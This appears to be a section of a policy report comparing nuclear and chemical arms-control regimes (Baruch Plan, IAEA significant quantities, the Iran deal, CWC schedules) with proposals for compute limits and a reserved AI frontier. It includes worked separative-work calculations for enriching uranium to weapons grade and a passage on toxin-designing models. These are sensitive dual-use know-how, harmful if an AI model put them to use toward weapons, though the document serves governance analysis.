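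The consultants saw three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough suitable plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. They called an activity dangerous if it solved any of the three, as it stood or after small alterations. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a country with only a mine was years away from a bomb. To count as safe, an activity had to be physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, even with little supervision and regardless of what its operators intended.

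| Activity | Classification in 1946 |
|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe |
| Running small reactors on denatured fuel | Safe |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe if someone supervises their design, construction and operation |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous |
| Enriching uranium by any known method | Dangerous |
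| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Dangerous |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous |

For installations that used nuclear material, the classification depended on both the quality and the quantity of the material. "Denatured" means that someone has mixed in a substance that makes the material hard to explode:

| | Small amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
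| **Denatured** | Safe, unless the installation makes large amounts of bomb material | Possibly safe with supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Possibly safe with supervision | Dangerous |

Outsiders would have depended on the Authority for their fuel, because only dangerous plants could make it. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would have remained an international monopoly. An AI consortium that sold access to its models would create a similar dependence, and a country that quarrelled with it could lose access.

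The consultants expected their lists to change because the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed". They wrote that no control agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to re-examine that line, which was one reason to give the Authority its own research programme. They also asked how the Authority could withdraw an activity from national hands if a discovery showed that it was dangerous. By then companies might have built reactors and cities might depend on the power. An AI consortium would face the same difficulty whenever it lowered a limit that companies had planned around.

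### The assumption about denaturing

Denaturing adds a different isotope, which is a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Two of the three safe activities depended on this technique. Without it, outsiders could have kept tracers and perhaps some small research reactors, but not power stations.

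The consultants cautioned that a country could remove the added isotope with complex plants and considerable skill, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Secrecy rules prevented them from publishing the technical details, and many readers put too much faith in denaturing.

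On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped to write the original report. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take some months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. For some materials, denaturing would only make a bomb much less powerful.

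The scientists still expected denaturing to help as part of a wider system of controls. But their correction meant that inspectors would need to do more than check the fuel in a reactor, because the warning time also depended on whether the country had a hidden separation plant. A consortium would face a comparable problem if it gave outsiders a strong model on the grounds that the model refused dangerous requests, since that protection would last only until someone removed the refusals.

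### What the Baruch Plan kept

Bernard Baruch presented the official American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the division between dangerous and non-dangerous activities but conceded that it was "not hard and fast". Baruch argued that only the best-informed agency in the world could decide where the line should be. The Authority would manage all production of bomb material in dangerous quantities and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Nations could operate research reactors, use tracers and produce some power under licence. The Authority would lease them denatured material, though Baruch said the public seemed to have "overestimated" denaturing as a safety measure.

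Baruch weakened one part of the reservation. Mining companies objected to international ownership, and he asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control varying from place to place. He also added penalties that no great power could veto.

An exclusive right makes inspection easier, as Baruch explained. If only the Authority may lawfully run a certain kind of plant, any other such plant is an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors need not work out what its owner intends. An AI consortium with an exclusive right to very large training runs would gain the same advantage. The advantage is smaller for data centres, because the same chips can do both permitted and reserved work.

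A government could still have seized a plant reserved for the Authority, because the plants would have stood in many countries. Baruch warned that a government that did so might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A government that hosted a consortium's data centre might move much faster, because it could seize a finished model.

The Soviet Union rejected international ownership and inspection as interference in its internal affairs, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The Authority was never created, so nobody knows whether it could have kept its boundary up to date or persuaded countries to give up activities it reclassified as dangerous.

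### Enrichment levels and significant quantities

Instead, the system that emerged lets countries enrich uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what they do with it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can make both, so a plant's equipment does not clearly show its purpose.

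The IAEA divides low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent. It also defines a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for uranium below 20 per cent, and 8 kilograms for plutonium. The threshold is higher for low-enriched uranium because it needs more processing before anyone can use it in a weapon. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so a bomb could contain less. The IAEA uses them to set goals for its inspections.

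### How much work remains at 20 per cent

Twenty per cent seems a long way from 90, but most of the work is already done by then. Enrichment plants commonly use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the uranium-238. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a value function for uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

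The work needed is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. Suppose a plant turns natural uranium (0.711 per cent) into 1 kilogram at 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the uranium-235 that comes out, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.25 kilograms of feed. The work is:

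1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units

If the plant stops at 20 per cent, the same feed gives about 4.55 kilograms of product. The work is then:

4.55 × 0.832 + 213.70 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 174 units

The plant has therefore done 174 of the 193 units of work, about nine tenths, by the time it reaches 20 per cent. The early stages take the most work because they process so much material. By 20 per cent, the plant has discarded almost 214 of the original 218 kilograms.

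The last column of this table assumes that the plant can do 5,000 units of work a year and has to produce one significant quantity of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges or build a weapon.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far (units) | Share of total work | Time left |
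|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 124 | 64% | 20 weeks |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98% | 9 days |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 | 100% | None |

A plant could shorten the last step further by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, but it would need to start with more uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

A limit can thus look far from the forbidden end of its scale even when little work remains to get there. Anyone setting a limit for AI should ask how long a developer at the limit would need to cross it, and whether inspectors would notice in that time.

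Training compute is simpler in one respect, because a model trained with a tenth of a forbidden amount still needs the other nine tenths to reach it. But a large developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could continue a run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days. The remaining effort may be much smaller if the developer starts from someone else's trained model.

### The limits on Iran

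The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited both the enrichment level and the size of Iran's uranium stockpile. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, at that level. That much gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA considers a significant quantity in highly enriched uranium, so Iran would have fallen well short of that quantity even if it had enriched its entire stockpile further. The 3.67 per cent limit alone would not have been enough, since a large enough stockpile at that level could have supplied material for many bombs with nearly two thirds of the enrichment work already done.

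Iran began to exceed both limits in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal, and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes what followed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and attempts to restore the deal failed. United Nations resolutions that the deal had suspended came back into force later in 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations.

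Diplomats have returned to the old numbers and methods. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that a US–Iranian memorandum of June 2026 called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, which is much the same idea as denaturing. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) cited unnamed sources quoted by Al Arabiya as saying that mediators had proposed capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent again.

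A precise enrichment limit is of little use if inspectors cannot reach the material, and nobody outside Iran can confirm how much material it has. The IAEA's last estimate of the highly enriched stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent, that would contain more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites on 19 November, when four Western governments pressed it to do so (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*,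 2026).

### Why compute is harder to measure than enrichment

An inspector with access to uranium can measure a sample's enrichment in a laboratory. The result doesn't depend on who enriched it, how many attempts failed or whether the owner kept honest records. An inspector can also count a finished model's parameters, but cannot work out its training compute from them, because the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer used or how much synthetic data it generated. For that, the inspector would need trustworthy records or a way to monitor the chips during training.

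The link between the measurement and the danger is also more stable for uranium. With the same feed and waste, a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1946. Centrifuges use far less electricity per unit of work than the wartime plants did, just as newer chips make each FLOP cheaper. But better training methods also reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given ability. The counterpart in enrichment would be a way to make weapons-grade uranium with a fraction of the separative work, and none exists.

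Models also have no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" threshold. A country with 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has to produce or steal more to reach that threshold, but a developer with one copy of a dangerous model can make as many as its computers can hold. A limit on stockpiles, which the Iran deal relied on heavily, therefore makes more sense for AI chips than for models.

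### The 150-kiloton precedent

MIRI's precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty is in some ways a closer match for a compute limit. But it bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is a precedent for a universal limit such as MIRI's and is less useful for deciding whether a consortium should be exempt.

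Scher and colleagues say the cap at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and they expect a compute cap to work similarly. Both caps restrict a step in development that other governments may be able to detect, and neither requires anyone to judge how dangerous the finished product is. A compute cap would also reduce the risk of accidentally crossing an unknown and irreversible threshold, a benefit that Scher and colleagues acknowledge has no nuclear parallel.

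The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is weaker support for the view that numerical limits prevent disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what 150 kilotons meant but had trouble measuring the yield of each other's tests from a distance. Washington accused Moscow of probable violations in the 1980s, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to check. Because designers couldn't predict yields exactly, the two governments had also agreed not to treat one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations. A consortium would need a similar rule for training runs that end slightly above their planned total.

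Where governments set a limit can depend heavily on what they can verify. Scher and colleagues mention another test ban, the 1963 treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft similarly leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because smaller clusters would be increasingly hard to find.

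## The chemical weapons schedules as a model

Toxic chemicals have no single scale of danger comparable to uranium enrichment, so governments control them through the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a general ban with a set of lists. The convention has been in force since 1997. It has 193 member states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. A consortium could similarly draw its boundary by listing abilities, training methods and types of model instead of choosing one number.

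### A ban by purpose

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon largely by its owner's intentions. All toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) count as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine to treat water, even though chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

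This rule, the general-purpose criterion, covers substances that nobody has invented yet. The condition about types and quantities makes it easier to apply. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can compare what a plant makes with what its stated purpose requires. For example, several tonnes of nerve agent would be far more than a laboratory needs to test gas masks.

### The three schedules

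The schedules determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to routine inspection, but they do not define what is illegal. According to UK government guidance (2016), they roughly reflect each chemical's commercial use and its relevance to chemical warfare.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main criteria** | A past weapon, or high potential as one; little or no peaceful use | A significant risk as a weapon or precursor; no large-scale commercial production | A past weapon, or some other risk; may have large-scale commercial production |
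| **Examples** | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Amiton, BZ, thiodiglycol | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine |
| **Declaration** | All production, except by laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Sites handling over 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals or 1 tonne of precursors a year | Sites making over 30 tonnes a year |
| **Inspection** | Regular visits and on-site instruments | Sites handling over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year |

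The Schedule 2 amounts come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the Schedule 3 amounts from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Some factories must report even if they make nothing on the lists, because they could switch to making listed chemicals. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, gives the threshold as 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A data centre could similarly switch from permitted training to reserved work.

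Inspections are lighter for the less dangerous chemicals. Inspectors may stay at a Schedule 2 site for 96 hours after giving 48 hours' notice, but at a Schedule 3 site for only 24 hours after five days' notice. The yearly limit on inspections for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined is three plus 5 per cent of a country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower, so a country with 200 such sites would have at most 13. A chemical plant cannot easily hide hundreds of tonnes of chemicals, so five days' notice may be acceptable there, but an AI developer could copy a model and remove the evidence in an afternoon.

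### The small-scale facility

Schedule 1 comes closest to a reserved frontier. A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. At the facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. The country may also make small amounts elsewhere, such as up to 10 kilograms a year at one other facility for protective purposes.

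The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member state to have its own facility. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would allow up to 193 national laboratories to build reserved models, so the consortium would not have a monopoly.

A consortium could still borrow two of the facility's safeguards. The facility has its own upper limit, which MAGIC lacks. The OPCW also inspects the facility without running it, whereas a consortium that inspected its own laboratory would be judging itself. The limits on vessels resemble the caps on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* because both restrict how quickly a facility could exceed its permitted total.

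Members may not supply Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join. Intelsat for AGI would similarly cut off AI-related trade with countries that refuse its terms.

### How the lists change

An ordinary amendment to the Convention needs a special conference, and one vote against it is enough to block it. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure:

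1. A member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend approval or rejection.
3. The recommendation stands if no member objects within another 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the members.
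4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the conference chooses another period.

If the Council takes all the time allowed and nobody objects, the process lasts about a year.

Members agreed the first changes to the schedules in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents reportedly developed by Soviet scientists. Guatemala and Russia raised the possibility of changing the schedules that April, but *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the process could not begin until a country made a formal proposal.

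| Date | Event | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 0 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends approval | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the proposal and a revised Russian one | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

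The last date comes from the OPCW's consolidated text (2019). Russia's objection added about eight months, and the whole process took 27 months from the Salisbury poisoning. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered reports of such agents as early as 2011 but could not confirm them. A consortium might likewise hear rumours of a powerful new training method long before it had enough evidence to list the method.

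Such delays would be much more serious for AI. The time horizons that METR measures have doubled about every four months. At that rate, they would grow roughly 30-fold in 600 days, and eightfold even under the unopposed procedure. A consortium would need some way to list an item immediately and confirm the decision later.

### Broad entries and the Navalny case

The joint proposal tried to cover related chemicals in advance by describing families of them. Kelle calculates that these families contain about 3 × 10¹¹ possible molecules, not counting variations that include rings. Russia objected that some of the molecules might not be very toxic, and proposed much narrower groups.

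Even the broad families left gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The agent combined features of two of the new entries.

The general-purpose criterion made the agent a chemical weapon anyway, but that did not settle who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia for an explanation, and Kelle reports that Russia sent documents that did not address their concerns. The 45 countries could then have requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool for checking compliance. Kelle doubts an inspection would have proved who was responsible and expects it would have divided the members further. A catch-all can prevent a developer from arguing that an unlisted method is legal, but governments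 must still be willing to enforce it.

### A model AI schedule

None of the consortium plans described above has schedules of this kind. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have layers defined by risk but leave scientists to decide which systems belong in each. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which is a prohibition, restricts certain kinds of research and expects governments to draw on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. The following schedule is therefore a hypothetical example, and its figures are placeholders:

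| | Reserved for the consortium | Licensed | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abilities** | Doing most of an AI research team's work | Designing new toxic chemicals | Completing long software projects without supervision |
| **Training methods** | Reinforcement learning on AI research tasks, above 10²³ FLOP | The same method, from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP | Reinforcement learning on other programming tasks, above 10²³ FLOP |
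| **Types of model** | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP; copies of the consortium's unreleased models | General-purpose models from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | General-purpose models from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |

As in the chemical schedules, the lists would sort work by how dangerous it is and how much ordinary use it has. The reserved list would cover work that could let an outsider catch up with the consortium or cause a catastrophe. The licensed list would cover work that is also dangerous but that many people have a good reason to do. The declared list would cover common work that could contribute to something worse. If several entries applied to a project, the strictest would determine its treatment. Large data centres would report their chips and how they use them even if they did no listed work.

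A schedule like this can cover a small model that a compute limit would miss. Suppose a drug company uses 10²² FLOP to train a model that designs medicines. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites research showing that such systems can easily be made to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which are not on official watchlists. The company would need a licence, which might require it to protect the model from theft, but it could continue its medical work.

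*The LLM Mirage* recommends judging whether a model has this ability by scoring the predicted toxicity, novelty and ease of synthesis of the compounds it designs, rather than by testing its knowledge of chemistry.

The compute figures for training methods serve the same purpose as the 100-gram exception for laboratories. A university could study a reserved method on a tiny model, just as a medical laboratory can make a little of a Schedule 1 chemical. There could be no such exception for finished models with a reserved ability, because anyone with one copy can make more.

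### Why the list would need a catch-all

Without a general ban, developers could use any powerful method that the consortium had not yet listed. The ban might forbid outsiders from pursuing a reserved AI ability by any method, and require the type and scale of each project to fit its stated purpose. Suppose a company says it is training a customer-service assistant, but half the practice tasks are problems in AI research. An inspector could object to the mismatch without proving what the company intended.

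European law already combines a general criterion with a numerical threshold. The AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold creates only a presumption, so a model trained with less compute can also qualify.

Purpose is a less reliable guide for AI than for chemicals. A developer trying to improve a programming assistant might accidentally produce a model that can automate AI research, whereas nobody produces a tonne of sarin without intending to. A catch-all would therefore have to cover results as well as intentions, which brings back the problem of measuring a model's abilities before it exists. Developers would also find it hard to know in advance what the ban covered, so they would need binding rulings before they started work, preferably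 from someone other than the consortium that competes with them.

### Why methods are harder to list than molecules

Chemists can identify a molecule from a sample. After the Salisbury poisoning, several laboratories working independently for the OPCW found the same chemical that Britain had reported. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that countries declared between 1997 and 2023, with their registry numbers. But Kelle notes that officials without training in chemistry may struggle to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family.

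A training method leaves no such reliable trace in a finished model, so inspectors would again depend on the developer's records. To check restrictions on research, Scher and colleagues also rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Developers can also rename a method. Under the hypothetical schedule, a company could save its model's successful attempts at AI research tasks, train on them, and call this fine-tuning on synthetic data rather than reinforcement learning. The consortium could list both methods, but so many developers fine-tune on synthetic data that the entry would cover much harmless work.

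Entries for today's methods would also go out of date. Sarin's entry remains useful because sarin is as toxic now as it was in 1997. Current AI depends on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but Scher and colleagues warn that other approaches might need far less computation. A list of abilities would be less affected by such a change than a list of methods, though it would be harder to enforce. MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach for runs in its monitored band, where developers may use only approved techniques.

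The chemical schedules have a political advantage that AI schedules would lack. The most dangerous chemicals have little or no peaceful use, so industry loses almost nothing when governments restrict them. But a model that could automate AI research would be one of the most valuable products a company could sell. Companies would have a strong reason to oppose placing it in the reserved column, and governments that wanted the economic benefits might support them.

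Publishing a list can also spread dangerous knowledge, a concern OPCW members often raised when they discussed the Novichok proposals. If a consortium discovered a much better training method and put it on a public list, every secret project would learn that the method worked. If it kept the entry secret, law-abiding developers could not know to avoid the method. Public schedules are therefore better suited to methods that are already widely known. The consortium would have to keep its own discoveries secret and rely on the catch-all if an outsider found them independently.

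## Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed FLOP limit permits stronger models every year. An authority that wants to keep the same abilities reserved has to lower the limit. It is hard to say how quickly, because estimates of the yearly improvement range from about twofold to several hundredfold.

### The lowering rule

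Suppose an ability takes R₀ FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that amount by g each year. After t years it takes R₀ ÷ gᵗ. A limit that is just low enough to keep the ability out of outsiders' reach must shrink at the same rate:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

C₀ is the limit at the start. The time the limit takes to fall to some lower value, C₁, is:

t = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log g

*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 for g. This table applies three rates to a starting limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure in Forethought's draft treaty:

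| | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

At the fastest rate, the limit would drop below 10²² FLOP within three years. MIRI's draft exempts runs that small from approval.

An error in the rate compounds each year. If the authority assumes that g is 3 when it is really 10, the limit will be 37 times too high after three years. If it makes the opposite mistake, the limit will be 37 times too low.

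The same arithmetic applies to any delay before a treaty takes effect. After the one to two years that MIRI allowed for, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the delay if g is 3, or between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if g is 60.

### Where the rates come from

The low end of the range is the historical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study estimated how much less compute language models needed over time to predict text equally well. The compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.83-fold improvement a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

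This average includes large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the invention of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so some of what looked like steady discovery of better algorithms may have come from larger runs.

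Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit would stop outsiders' runs from growing, so outsiders might gain less from such techniques than the consortium would. An authority that measured progress on the consortium's largest runs could therefore lower the limit on outsiders too fast.

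Small experiments can distinguish the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

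Comparisons of finished models give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of ability and directly estimates how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. The estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points. Short gaps between releases can also distort the results. A fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would become 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, when scaled up to a year.

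The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Grok 4 has the same problem. It implies that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 190 a year, but much of this apparent progress may come from choosing an inefficient model as the starting point, since GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far less compute.

The figure of 60 comes from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher of MIRI, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing AI capability.

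These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Estimates based on text prediction leave out post-training, and Patel and Han used only public methods on very small models. Comparisons of finished models include every improvement, as well as gains from compute that the training total may miss, such as the compute another model used to generate synthetic data. These comparisons are the most relevant to setting a boundary, since outsiders would use every lawful method they had, but they are also the noisiest. A rate of 3 is probably too slow for setting the boundary. After citing that figure, MIRI added that the trend in more recent data appeared much faster.

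### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published unusually detailed evidence about recent progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict unseen text before any post-training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.9 would score 0.11.

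METR analysed results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

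Neither figure is a value of g, because both better methods and more compute lower loss, and OpenAI's chart shows the models' dates rather than their training compute. Suppose a new model performs as though it was trained with 40 times as much compute as last year's. Better methods account for a factor of ten if OpenAI used four times as much compute, but only a factor of two if it used 20 times as much.

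The acceleration may not last, either. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once around March 2026. If that is right, an authority that extrapolated the steeper trend would lower its limit much too fast.

The measurements are also open to question. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output.

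Loss would also be a poor guide to lowering the limit because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An authority that based its limit on OpenAI's loss would hardly have lowered it between 2023 and late 2025, even though the company's models improved enormously.

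*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a different use that Pachocki has for the measure. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The plan relies on voluntary restraint by competing companies, but a consortium could borrow the idea. If a better method reached the forbidden loss with a tenth of the compute, the run would still be forbidden, so nobody would have to lower the limit.

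Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees two drawbacks in using loss this way. According to Lorica's summary of his argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. The second drawback also applies to compute limits. Efficiency research is more valuable to a company that cannot get a stronger model by buying more compute, so the limit itself may raise g.

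### Measuring the rate directly

An authority could estimate g by repeating Patel and Han's experiment at the size of its own limit. No published plan includes such a test, but it might work like this:

1. Train a reference model at the limit with the best public methods, and score it.
2. A year later, train several smaller models with the newest public methods.
3. Find the smallest one that matches the old score, and set the new limit at its training compute.

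Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a model trained with that much compute completes 40 per cent of a set of tasks. A year later, models trained with 10²³, 2 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP complete 33, 40 and 49 per cent of the same tasks. The model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP matches the old score with a fifth of the compute, so g is 5 and the new limit is 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, the three new models would cost roughly $800,000. The same test at 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $800 million. The authority could save money by using smaller models, but it might then miss techniques that only help large runs. The test would also miss any method a company had kept secret.

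### Who changes the number

Even a good estimate is useless if the authority can't act on it in time. Under the chemical weapons treaty, adding a chemical to the schedules takes about a year if nobody objects. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a compute limit that took as long to change would be ten times too high by the time it was lowered.

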